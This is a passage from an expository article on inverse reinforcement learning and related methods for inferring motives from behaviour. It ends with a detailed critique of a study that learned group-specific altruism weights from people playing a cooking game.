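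The method also takes a lot of computation, because Q-values depend on the reward function, so the learner has to solve the MDP again for each candidate. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. It moves through the space of reward functions in small random steps, spending more time on the more probable ones. The 2024 paper *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a successor called ValueWalk.

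### Maximum-entropy IRL

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. It describes each path by its *features*, such as the number of miles on each type of road, and assumes that the path's reward is a weighted sum of these features. It builds on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which showed that, under this assumption, a learner whose average features match the demonstrator's earns the same reward on average, whatever the weights are.

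Many different mixtures of paths can have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with maximum entropy, which is the one that shows no preference beyond those needed to match the demonstrations. When actions have certain outcomes, this leads to a simple formula:

P(path) is proportional to exp(total reward of the path)

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. The learner finds the weights by repeating four steps:

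1. Propose a weight for each feature.
2. Compute the policy that follows from those weights, working backwards from the end of the path to find how much probability each action deserves.
3. Work forwards from the start to find how often this policy would visit each state, and compare the resulting features with those in the demonstrations.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that occurs more often in the demonstrations than under the policy, lower the weight of any that occurs less often, and start again.

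The backward and forward passes let the learner avoid listing every path, which would be impossible in a large network. The game has only two paths, and w is the only unknown weight. The table shows the first five rounds if w starts at zero and rises by 0.05 for each percentage point by which the policy shares too little.

| Round | w | Predicted sharing | Shortfall from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.7% | 15.3 points |
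| 2 | 0.76 | 9.6% | 10.4 points |
| 3 | 1.28 | 15.2% | 4.8 points |
| 4 | 1.52 | 18.6% | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1.59 | 19.7% | 0.3 points |

The learner settles at 1.61, the same value that fits best in Bayesian IRL with β = 1.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They recorded over 100,000 miles of driving, divided it into about 13,000 trips, and discarded those that were too short, circular or noisy. They modelled the road network as an MDP with more than 300,000 states and described each route by 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns. After fitting the feature weights to a fifth of the remaining trips, they predicted the routes of the other 7,403 trips from their start and end points.

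On average, 78.8 per cent of the predicted route overlapped with the driver's actual route. A model that always chose the fastest route reached 72.4 per cent, so the drivers were evidently giving up some time for something else. Ziebart and colleagues could use the fitted weights to convert each type of turn into an equivalent number of seconds of driving, much as w expresses the worth of sharing in points. The advantage over other forms of IRL was smaller, as a model that used softmax choice at each junction, as Bayesian IRL does, reached 77.3 to 77.7 per cent. All the test trips took place on the same roads as the training trips, so the results don't show how well the weights would predict driving in another city.

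The two models can give different estimates of w from the same choices. Suppose the detour splits after its first step into two corridors of equal length, both leading to the lever. Maximum entropy counts each corridor as a separate path, which makes sharing more likely at any given w. A w of only 0.92 then explains the same 20 per cent. A model that applies softmax at each junction compares only the best path in each direction, so its estimate stays at 1.61.

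Ziebart and colleagues consider the junction-by-junction model the faulty one, because it can give unequal probabilities to equally good routes depending on where they branch. That is a serious drawback for predicting routes. But adding a second corridor to the lever probably doesn't make someone more likely to share. Maximum entropy predicts that it does, which is the same mistake a softmax learner makes when there are two identical "give" buttons.

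### How the answer depends on β

So far β has been 1, but the 20 per cent figure fits other values just as well, provided β × (w − 3) equals −1.39. If β is 2, w must be 2.31 instead of 1.61, because more consistent players would share 20 per cent of the time only if the detour were closer to being worthwhile.

The difference matters once conditions change. Suppose someone opens a door that shortens the detour from 7 steps to 5, so that sharing means giving up 1 point instead of 3. With β = 1, the learner predicts that 65 per cent of players will share. With β = 2, it predicts 93 per cent. Having only 100 players adds some uncertainty, but less than the gap between these predictions. The 95 per cent range is 53 to 75 per cent if β is 1 and 89 to 96 per cent if β is 2, so the two ranges do not overlap.

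If β is below about 0.46, w even becomes negative. The learner then infers that the 20 players who shared disliked sharing and took the detour by chance.

Observing choices at a second cost would help determine β and w. If 65 per cent of players shared at a cost of 1, β would be 1 and w would be 1.61. If 93 per cent did, β would be 2 and w would be 2.31. Choices at a third cost would test whether the softmax formula was right.

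The formula could fail because the 100 players are different people. If 20 of them would always share and the other 80 never would, sharing would stay at 20 per cent when the cost fell to 1, and no single combination of w and β could fit both results. The taxi study has a similar limitation. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the weights may describe the drivers on average without describing any one of them.

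### What the agent gained instead

IRL can infer that an agent cares about something only if the reward function has a feature for it. If the programmer includes the player's own points but leaves out the lever, the model treats the detour as just a longer walk. It can then fit 20 per cent sharing only by assuming that players care less about points than expected, which amounts to setting w to zero and β to 0.46. With these values, it predicts that 39 per cent will share if sharing loses them only 1 point, and no more than 50 per cent even if it loses them nothing.

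If 80 of the 100 players had taken the detour, the same learner would have made a worse error. It would have inferred that players wanted to lose points and predicted that even more of them would take a longer detour.

In early IRL methods, researchers chose the features by hand. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that many of these methods expressed the reward as a weighted sum of those features, and it uses a neural network instead. A network can combine its inputs in more complicated ways, but it still can't learn that the player cares about the partner if no input records what happens to the partner.

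Including the right feature may not be enough if it never varies separately from others. The lever always sends 10 points, so a w of 1.61 could mean that λ is 0.16, that players enjoy pulling levers, or that they feel they ought to pull this one. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by changing the size of the gift or disconnecting the lever.

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, designed an experiment with this problem in mind. Participants acted as a manager choosing one drink for two guests, and saw how much each guest would like each of four drinks. In one example, the first drink (utilities of 3 and 4) has the smallest gap between the guests, the second (5 and 8) is best for whoever is worse off, the third (4 and 11) has the highest total, and the fourth (2 and 12) makes one guest as happy as possible.

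In most of Gates and colleagues' other examples, the same drink was best by several of these standards. They therefore presented many finely balanced choices and used statistical tests and maximum-entropy IRL to tell the standards apart. The standard of helping the worse-off guest explained the choices best. But the result ranks only four standards, which the researchers chose in advance, and they acknowledge that people may use others.

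### Copying the behaviour

An observer who wants a program to act like the players may not need a reward function. Course notes from Stanford University distinguish two approaches to imitation learning: copying the expert's policy directly, and learning the expert's reward and deriving a policy from it. The simplest form of direct copying is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action from the situation.

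In the detour game, a cloned policy shares 20 per cent of the time. If its input records only that the player is at the fork, it still shares 20 per cent of the time when the cost falls to 1, because its input has not changed. Adding the cost as an input makes no difference if every demonstration had a cost of 3, since the policy has no examples of how a different cost affects the choice.

Demonstrations at several costs would change this. A standard way to clone a choice between two actions is logistic regression, which here would fit:

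log odds of sharing = a − b × cost

This is the softmax formula with b in place of β and a in place of βw. If 20 per cent of players share when it means giving up a reward of 3, and 65 per cent share when it means giving up 1, behaviour cloning and IRL both predict that about 40 per cent will share when it means giving up 2. For a single choice with the right inputs, the two methods can be the same model with different names for the parameters.

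IRL and imitation differ in how they handle a change in the environment that no input captures. If someone locks the lever and hides the key down another corridor, an IRL learner with the new map can work out how many steps sharing now takes and recalculate its policy. A cloned policy needs new demonstrations. The Gradient quotes Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says more cautiously that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the new problem differs mildly from the old one. A learned reward can't be a reliable guide if many different rewards explain the same demonstrations but imply different behaviour in the new setting.

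Behaviour cloning also has trouble with long sequences. If a cloned policy has a 1 per cent chance of leaving the demonstrated route at each step, it will have left it in about 40 per cent of runs after 50 steps. It may then be in a state that no demonstrator reached, so it has no examples to follow. A variant called DAgger reduces this problem by asking the expert what to do in the states that the policy reaches.

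On the other hand, cloning does not require a value for β, a list of motives or a map. When conditions stay the same, it predicts the players' choices at least as well as an IRL learner with the wrong assumptions. Cloning doesn't infer motives, so its output can't wrongly attribute rule-following to kindness. People can still make such errors when they treat the cloned policy as evidence of what the players want.

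*Adversarial imitation* also copies behaviour, but lets the program practise. A network learns to distinguish the program's actions from the demonstrator's, while the program learns to act so that the network can't. This method needs demonstrations and an environment to practise in, and usually produces only a policy. Because the program has to match whole sequences, it gets practice at returning to the demonstrated route. In the game, though, it would learn to share 20 per cent of the time, and if it practised with the shorter detour but the old demonstrations, training would still push it towards 20 per cent.

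Adversarial IRL uses the same contest to learn a reward function. That function may still apply when the amount players can give up changes, but the learner again has to assume how consistently they choose, so with data from only one amount it still cannot separate w from β.

### Comparing pairs of outcomes

Demonstrations show which option an agent ranks first but reveal little about how it ranks the others. Suppose the game has a third path, which also takes 7 steps but passes no lever. Players who always take the direct path never reveal whether they would prefer the detour with the lever to the one without. An observer could find out by asking them to choose between recordings of the two detours.

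Researchers usually convert such comparisons into a reward function with the *Bradley-Terry model*:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

This is softmax choice between two options with β set to 1. The learner adjusts the reward function until the predicted preferences match the answers as closely as possible. The predictions depend only on differences in reward, so adding 5 to every outcome's reward would not change them.

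Both longer paths give up the same amount of reward, so comparing them isolates what the lever is worth. If 90 per cent of players prefer the path with the lever, βw is about 2.2. Combining this with the 20 per cent who share when it means giving up a reward of 3 gives a β of about 1.2 and a w of about 1.8. Adding one comparison therefore separates β from w, which the original demonstrations could not do, provided that players are as consistent when they compare recordings as when they play.

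That may not be true, because someone who compares recordings does not have to walk the extra steps. She may say that sharing is the better outcome because she admires it, without being willing to give up 3 points herself. If half the people asked preferred the recording of the detour to the one of the direct path, a learner that set β at 1 would estimate w at 3. This estimate might fairly measure how much they approve of sharing, but it would overstate how many points they would give up to share.

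### Asking people directly

An observer can also ask people what they would do, or how many points they would give up. Their answers are *stated preferences*, and collecting them takes much less work than building an environment and waiting for people to act in it. But people may say they would give up more than they actually do when the choice is real. Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices *hypothetical bias*.

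Suppose that 50 of the 100 players say they would share at a cost of 3, but only 20 do when they play. With β = 1, a learner that treats the answers as real choices estimates w at 3 and predicts 88 per cent sharing at a cost of 1, instead of the 65 per cent it would predict from what the players did. Some questions produce little bias, as in the research on Americans that Delton and colleagues cite.

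Gates and colleagues similarly note that people do not always act as they say they do, and treat observed choices as a better guide. But their participants chose drinks for imaginary guests and gave up nothing themselves. When told to regard themselves as players in the task, participants shifted towards choices with the highest total utility. So even a careful series of choices may show what people think someone else should do, rather than what they would do if the choice affected them.

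The advantage of questions over the other methods is that an observer can ask for reasons. A player who says "I thought we had to pull the lever" has suggested an explanation that the observer could not have inferred from the 20 per cent figure. She may be wrong about her motives or want to make a good impression, but the observer can test her explanation by disconnecting the lever and seeing whether she still pulls it.

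### Demonstrators who teach

All these methods assume that the agent would have acted the same way without a learner watching. But people who know that a learner is watching may act differently to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot therefore tries to serve the human rather than adopt her desires as its own. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should learn to make her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

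In one example, each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She first makes either two of one item or one of each. The robot sees what she makes, and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. It starts out treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to the human, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she is maximising her immediate reward infers that θ is below 0.5. The average of the remaining values is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. By giving up 0.02 in her own turn, she gains 4.1 in the robot's. The same reasoning leads her to make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55.

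Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task, in which a human moved around a grid with areas of high and low reward and a robot used maximum-entropy IRL to infer where the rewards were. When the human maximised its own reward, it went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. When the human was teaching, it visited other rewarding areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot inferred the rewards more accurately and made better choices afterwards when it learned from teaching demonstrations. It learned most when it assumed a moderate β. With β near zero, it treated the demonstration as random, and with a very high β, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

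The simulated human knew how the robot would interpret its actions, which real teachers may not. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to teach this way, and that would mislead an observer who took their demonstrations for ordinary choices. Suppose sharing is worth 2 points to a player, and she gives up 3 points to take the detour so that a robot learns to share in later games, where sharing means giving up only 1. She loses 1 point overall in this game and gains 1 in each later one. An observer who assumed she was doing her best in a single game would wrongly conclude that w was at least 3.

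A learner that expects the player to be teaching may also make the opposite mistake and look for a lesson in an accidental wrong turn.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Possible misreading of a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL | Sequences of actions, a model of the environment, features, usually β | Reward function | Noise, or a dislike of points, if the real motive has no feature |
| Behaviour cloning | Situations and actions | Policy | A fixed habit, if costs never vary |
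| Adversarial imitation | Demonstrations and an environment for practice | Policy, sometimes a reward function | A rate of sharing to match at any cost |
| Pairwise comparisons | Judgements of which outcome is better | Reward function | Willingness to pay, when people only approve |
| Direct questions | Answers, sometimes with reasons | Stated preference | A firm intention, when people overstate what they would do |
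| Cooperative IRL | Actions of someone who may be teaching | Beliefs about the reward function, and a policy based on them | A lesson, when it was a mistake |

### Combining comparisons with IRL

Comparisons and demonstrations provide different information, so a learner can use one to fill gaps in the other. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to learn what a value such as sustainability means in a particular setting, then IRL to learn how much weight an agent gives that value.

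They illustrate this with a driver choosing between a short route through a congested city centre and a slightly slower highway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability rates the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4. She takes the highway, giving up some efficiency, the value she weights more, for a larger gain in sustainability. Her choice shows only that she weights efficiency less than about 2.7 times as heavily as sustainability, the ratio at which the routes would be equally good. The weights also depend on the units, so a weight of 2 has no meaning until each value has a fixed scale.

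The first stage fixes these scales. For each value separately, experts compare pairs of routes and say how much better one is than the other. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to express the answer as a number between 0 and 1. For sustainability, the highway would score 0.69 against the city route. The answers need to be graded because a ranking alone would not show whether a large gain in sustainability makes up for a small loss of efficiency. In the second stage, maximum-entropy IRL adjusts the weights until the resulting policy visits the same states and takes the same actions as the agent.

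Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in two environments. In the first, firefighters had to balance professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). Compared with firefighters who cared only about professionalism, those who cared only about proximity scored about 0.6 lower on professionalism and about 0.6 higher on proximity. The method recovered the weights they gave the two values to within about 0.002. It also predicted over 99 per cent of their preferences between random pairs of action sequences, even though they would never have chosen most of those sequences.

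The second environment was a network of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, where drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, but some of the estimated weights were wrong. One simulated driver gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The method estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so the driver's routes could not show which of the two mattered to it. The estimated weights still predicted 95 per cent of the driver's preferences between random pairs of routes, which is good enough for many purposes. But anyone who took the weights as a description of the driver's values would wrongly conclude that it valued sustainability.

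These tests were also easier than real ones would be. The comparisons came from the simulations' true reward functions rather than people's judgements, and in the second stage Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a limited set of demonstrations. The agents also chose as the method assumes, by maximising a weighted sum of the listed values, with other needs and goals deciding only ties. A real driver might take the highway because her sister lives beside it, and the method would have to attribute that choice to concern for one of its three values.

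## Learning altruism from people playing a cooking game

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents, so they could check the estimated weights against the true ones. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to people, whose true weights nobody knows. They recorded White and Latino Americans playing a video game in which a player can give up points to help a neighbour. They fitted a reward function to each group and applied part of it to a task about donating money. They conclude that a program can learn a group's altruistic values by observing its members.

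### Two kitchens and a bridge

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*. Two chefs work in adjoining kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl and carries it to a delivery area, which earns that chef 10 points. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch an onion. The chef on the left can help by leaving onions on a "cooperation bridge" between the kitchens, but then has less time to make soup.

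Oliveira and colleagues recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino Americans as more collectivist on average. Everyone played three 60-second rounds. In rounds 1 and 3, the participant had the easier kitchen, and the partner called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2, the participant had the harder kitchen, and a random half of participants had a partner who left onions on the bridge, while the other half had one who never did. Participants did not know that the partner was always a bot.

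Sharing an onion in this game usually gives up little of the player's reward, which is the score. A soup takes three trips with an onion, plus the delivery, and in this kitchen the bridge was closer than the pot. Sharing one onion should therefore take less than a third of the time a soup takes, so it gives up, on average, less than a third of a soup's reward, or 3.3 points. The amount also depends on timing, since sharing in the last few seconds gives up nothing because it is too late to finish another soup, but sharing slightly earlier could make the player miss a whole soup.

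Participants also lost no money by sharing. Oliveira and colleagues paid them $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered.

### Sharing in round 1

In round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered and White participants 0.14. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sharing varied much more within the groups than between them, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, so a person's group is a poor guide to how much that person shares. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in sharing.

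The groups also differed in gender balance. Men made up 48 per cent of the Latino participants and 22 per cent of the White ones, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues report that gender had twice as large an effect as cultural group. If so, the difference in gender balance would account for about half of the raw gap if they were comparing gender with the gap before adjustment, or about a third if they were comparing it with the gap after adjustment.

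Latino participants still shared significantly more after Oliveira and colleagues controlled for gender, age and politics, so gender does not explain the whole gap. But the learning algorithm received each group's recordings without that adjustment, so some of what it learned from the Latino recordings may reflect how men played.

### From recordings to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues used only round 1 for training. They cut each recording into *traces*, which start when the participant picks up an onion and end when the participant puts it on the bridge or in the pot. This produced 2,958 traces, 476 of which ended at the bridge. They trained one reward function on the White participants' traces and another on the Latino participants' traces. For comparison, they trained a third only on traces that ended at the bridge and a fourth only on traces that ended at the pot.

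The number of traces seems inconsistent with the sharing rates. If 476 onions went to the bridge and 2,482 to the pot, participants shared 0.19 onions for each one they cooked. Each soup takes three onions, so they shared about 0.58 per soup, far more than either group's rate of 0.14 or 0.24. Averaging over people instead of onions could explain some of the difference. But the numbers would agree well if these rates were onions shared per onion cooked, since the average over all 300 participants would then be 0.18. The comparison between the groups holds either way, but the amount they shared is uncertain by a factor of about three.

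The algorithm was a version of maximum-entropy IRL that uses a small neural network as the reward function. The network receives 18 numbers describing the current state of the game and returns a reward:

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the chef is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path to the stove, with an onion in hand | 4 |
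| Whether there is an onion on the bridge | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the pot | 1 |
| Whether the chef has an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other chef has an onion | 1 |

Training follows much the same cycle as in the taxi study, but the learner adjusts the network instead of a separate weight for each feature.

Oliveira and colleagues summarise each network by the reward it attaches to three of the inputs, scaled so that onions in the pot are worth 1. An onion on the bridge is worth 0.12 in the network trained on White participants and 0.38 in the one trained on Latino participants. The other chef having an onion is worth 0.08 and 0.27, respectively. They see these readable numbers as an advantage over large neural networks, whose behaviour is harder to explain.

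The last two numbers resemble the trade-off weight λ, but they compare two yes-or-no conditions rather than two payoffs, so a weight of 0.27 does not mean that Latino participants would give up 2.7 points for a partner to gain 10.

The weight may not measure a reward for helping either. A trace ends when the participant puts the onion down, so the partner can pick up a shared onion only after the trace is over. Any onion the partner holds during a trace must have been picked up earlier, either from its own store or from a previous gift. The weight could be higher for the Latino group because people who had shared one onion were more likely to see their partner carrying it while they fetched the next.

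### The sharing ratio

To compare the four reward functions, Oliveira and colleagues calculated what they call a sharing ratio:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing / average reward per step when cooking

The rewards are the learned ones, rescaled from 0 to 1. The four ratios come from the earlier version of the paper. The right-hand column below shows where each ratio falls on a scale from never sharing to always sharing.

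| Training data | Sharing ratio | Position between the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Only traces that ended at the pot | 0.43 | 0% |
| White participants | 0.45 | 6% |
| Latino participants | 0.65 | 63% |
| Only traces that ended at the bridge | 0.78 | 100% |

A reward function learned from people who never shared still has a ratio of 0.43, so a ratio of 0.65 does not mean that the agent shares 65 per cent of its onions. Oliveira and colleagues explain that sharing and cooking have some features in common, such as holding an onion, and these features earn a reward on either path. For the same reason, the ratio stays below 1 even when the training data contain only sharing.

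The ratios put the groups in the right order but exaggerate the difference between them. Latino participants shared about 1.7 times as much as White participants. Even if 0.24 means onions shared per onion cooked, Latino participants kept about four out of five onions for themselves. Yet their ratio is nearly two thirds of the way from never sharing to always sharing, while the White participants' ratio is barely above never sharing. A ratio of average rewards has no fixed relation to how often an agent shares, so it is a poor measure of a group's altruism.

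### Six new kitchens

To test whether the reward functions would carry over to new conditions, Oliveira and colleagues first moved the player, the onion store and the counters to create six new layouts. They applied the reward functions learned in the original kitchen without further training.

| Layout | Steps to share, compared with cooking | Ratio, White-trained | Ratio, Latino-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
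| Original | Fewer | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Fewer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Fewer | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Fewer | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | More | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | About the same | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 | More | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The Latino-trained agent has the higher ratio in every layout, as Oliveira and colleagues predicted. But the seven comparisons all use the same pair of reward functions, so they aren't independent. If chance or gender balance widened the gap in the original kitchen layout, the same would happen in the others.

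If the reward functions captured how people trade their own score against someone else's, sharing should become less attractive as it takes more steps. The ratio falls in layouts 4 and 5, but it is lowest in layout 5, where sharing takes about as many steps as cooking. The Latino-trained agent has its highest ratio, 0.81, in layout 6, where sharing takes more steps than cooking. That is higher than the ratio the agent trained only on sharing had in the original kitchen.

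Part of the reason is that the ratio uses the average reward per step. Suppose sharing takes 4 steps with an average reward of 0.5, and cooking takes 5 steps with an average of 0.8. The ratio is 0.63. If someone moves the bridge so that sharing takes 10 steps with the same average, the ratio is still 0.63, although sharing now takes 2.5 times as long.

No people played the new layouts, so nobody knows how much either group would have shared there. The test shows that the difference between the reward functions persists when the layout changes, but not that either function predicts human behaviour.

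### From onions to money

The second test, which Oliveira and colleagues added for the published version, uses a money-sharing task instead of the cooking game. An agent starts with 5 units of money and its partner with 2. At every step each of them loses 1 unit, or occasionally 2, and the agent decides whether to give the partner 1 unit. From time to time both receive a salary, which is 5, 10 or 15 units for the agent but always 2 for the partner. On average the agent earns about 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it can barely support itself. The partner also spends 1.2 but earns only about 0.25, so it will soon run out of money without help.

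The kitchen's reward functions cannot apply to this task directly, because it has no onions, bridge or stove. Oliveira and colleagues made the connection by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource", and kept the learned values. The agent's reward at each step was then:

1 if it has money + w × (1 if the partner has money) − 1 if its own balance falls to zero

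The weight w was 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained one. Two reference agents had weights of 0 and 1. Each agent then learned a policy through 100,000 practice episodes. The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the White-trained one, and still did so when Oliveira and colleagues changed the length of the episodes and the chance of a larger expense.

That result follows almost entirely from the weights. Let S be the total reward an agent expects from its own finances, and P the number of steps in which it expects the partner to have money. The agent chooses the policy with the highest S + wP. Suppose the best policy for w = 0.08 gives S₁ and P₁, and the best for w = 0.27 gives S₂ and P₂. Since each agent prefers its own policy to the other's:

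S₁ + 0.08P₁ ≥ S₂ + 0.08P₂

S₂ + 0.27P₂ ≥ S₁ + 0.27P₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves 0.19 × (P₂ − P₁) ≥ 0, so P₂ is at least as large as P₁. The agent with the larger weight must keep its partner supplied with money for at least as long as the other agent does, and it can do so only by donating. The argument requires only that both agents have found their best policies, so it holds regardless of where the two weights came from.

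A simplified version of the choice suggests why the difference between 0.08 and 0.27 was large enough to change decisions. Suppose that donating one unit gives a penniless partner money for one more step, and that q is the probability that the donation makes the agent run out one step sooner. Running out loses the agent its usual reward of 1 and adds a penalty of 1, so it should donate when w is greater than 2q. The White-trained agent therefore donates only if q is below 4 per cent, and the Latino-trained agent only if q is below 13.5 per cent.

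This also explains why, as Oliveira and colleagues report, the agents tended to donate when they had plenty of money and their partner had none. Any positive w would produce this pattern, because the reward depends on whether the partner has money and not on how much, so the pattern doesn't have to reflect sensitivity to need.

This task therefore used two numbers learned from people, and the researchers decided what those numbers meant. They could instead have used the kitchen's input for whether the chef is holding an onion, which seems closer to "I have the resource" than onions already in a pot. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed features can introduce bias, and they leave learning general features from many tasks to future work. Until a program can do that, the donation task shows how an agent would act if it applied a weight from one setting in another, but not whether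 people do this.

Oliveira and colleagues did not ask their participants to play the donation game, but they suggest this as the next test. They write that the AI would be "culturally misaligned" if Latino and White participants did not differ as the agents do. They also mention the anthropologist Lee Cronk's finding that Maasai men play a standard trust game differently when the researcher presents it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If describing a game differently can change how people share, switching from onions to money might too.

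### Would imitation have done as well?

Oliveira and colleagues accept that an agent trained only to copy each group would also have reproduced the difference between the groups in the original kitchen. They argue that a reward function has an advantage because it can apply wherever the same features recur. But they did not train a copying agent, so readers can't tell how large that advantage is.

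Such an agent would have been feasible. Science News Explores' *AI learned how to influence humans by watching a video game* describes another team that taught AI to play *Overcooked* in four ways, including by mimicking human players. Behaviour cloning with the same 18 inputs might even have coped with the new layouts, because those inputs include the chef's position relative to the bridge and the stove.

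A cloned policy could also have passed the donation test with the same help from a researcher, who would decide by hand that giving away a unit of money is like leaving an onion on the bridge. A policy that shares more onions would then donate more units. A fair comparison would have people play layouts in which sharing takes more or less time, then check which method better predicts how often they share.

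### What the inputs leave out

The inputs record where the onions are but not the score, the time remaining or the partner's calls for help, so the learner has no direct information about what a participant gives up by sharing. It can't distinguish someone who shares only in the last few seconds, when it is too late to make another soup, from someone who shares early and loses points. It also can't distinguish someone who shares only when asked from someone who shares unprompted.

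The groups may also have cared about the score to different degrees. The rewards have no natural unit, so Oliveira and colleagues express the other rewards relative to the reward for onions in the pot. If the groups cared equally about their partners but Latino participants cared less about points, which earned them no extra pay, Latino participants would still share more, and the learner would give them a higher weight on the partner's onion.

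Oliveira and colleagues recognise that flat pay may have widened the gap between the groups, and suggest paying participants for each soup. Giving up a soup would then cost participants money. Varying the payment per soup would show how much each group is willing to give up, as the switch-point method does for single choices.

They also concede that they measured only behaviour and did not ask participants what they believed or intended. Someone who suspected that the partner was a bot may have seen no one to help. The recordings would look the same whether someone shared out of concern for the partner or because they thought that answering the exclamation marks was part of the task.

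A learner that absorbs whatever a group does will also absorb its prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this risk and propose filtering what the AI observes and how it acts. But the filters would need a standard of acceptable behaviour that doesn't come from the observations.

### After receiving help

Participants whose partner helped them in round 2 roughly doubled their sharing between rounds 1 and 3, while those whose partner did not help shared about as much as before. Since Oliveira and colleagues assigned the partners at random, the help very probably caused the difference. Both groups had practice and a minute in the harder kitchen, so neither of those can explain it.

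This makes it hard to treat sharing in round 1 as a direct measure of how much people value others. One minute of generous treatment changed sharing by a larger proportion than the gap of about 70 per cent between the two groups. The groups also differed significantly only in round 1, so an agent trained on round 3 might have learned a smaller difference between them, or none that the data could support.

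A change in behaviour need not mean a change in values. Participants may always have preferred to return favours, but could not show it until someone did them one. Or they may have learned from their partner that sharing was normal in this game. Some may also have shared little in round 1 mainly because they had not understood the bridge, rather than out of indifference. Before playing, participants had to show that they could move around, carry ingredients to the stove and deliver a soup, but Oliveira and colleagues do not list passing an onion as one of the requirements. Participants who received help in round 2 then saw how the bridge worked and how useful it was.

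These explanations predict different behaviour. A participant who returns favours should share more with the partner who helped than with a stranger, while one who has learned a norm, or how the bridge works, should share more with anyone. The IRL agents could not represent any of this because their inputs do not include the partner's earlier behaviour. They would predict the same sharing in round 3 as in round 1, whether or not the partner had helped.

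Oliveira and colleagues describe the change as people adjusting to the behaviour of others, and they define culture as something people continually reshape. On that view, an AI should keep learning as its surroundings change, and a value can be worth learning even if it isn't fixed. This is reasonable, but it gives up some of the claimed advantage of reward functions, which is that they stay useful when behaviour changes with the situation.

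### Claims and follow-up

The public accounts of the study contain stronger claims than the paper. The University of Washington, where most of the research took place, announced that the agents "learned the altruistic values of the group they were trained on". The study's senior author, Rajesh Rao, said in the announcement that he expected the approach to scale with more data, and that a company could use it to tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), from SDSU, another co-author's university, likewise describes IRL as inferring the values behind people's behaviour.

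Oliveira and colleagues call the work a proof of concept. They point out that it covers only two groups and one kind of altruism, and that results from a simple game may not generalise to real situations, where there may be no clearly right choice. They also write that researchers would still need to test how far such a model reflects a group's values.

Published replications or critiques are hard to find as of October 2026. Work by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues earlier in the year, though not a reply, suggests that a stronger test would need a measure of the agents' values that does not depend on the learner. For people, that could be the Lambda Slider or a series of real donations. If the altruism weight learned from each participant's play predicted how much that person later gave away, there would be much better reason to think that the learner had found a value people carry from one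 situation to another.

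## When different rewards explain the same behaviour

Oliveira and colleagues interpreted a weight on the partner's onion as altruism. More recordings of the same kitchen would have made their estimate of the weight more precise, but rewards for different things could have produced the same play. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, up to stated ambiguities. An agent's policy is usually identifiable, because an observer who watches for long enough can count how often the agent takes each action in each situation, but the reward function behind the policy usually isn't.

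### Three rewards for one onion

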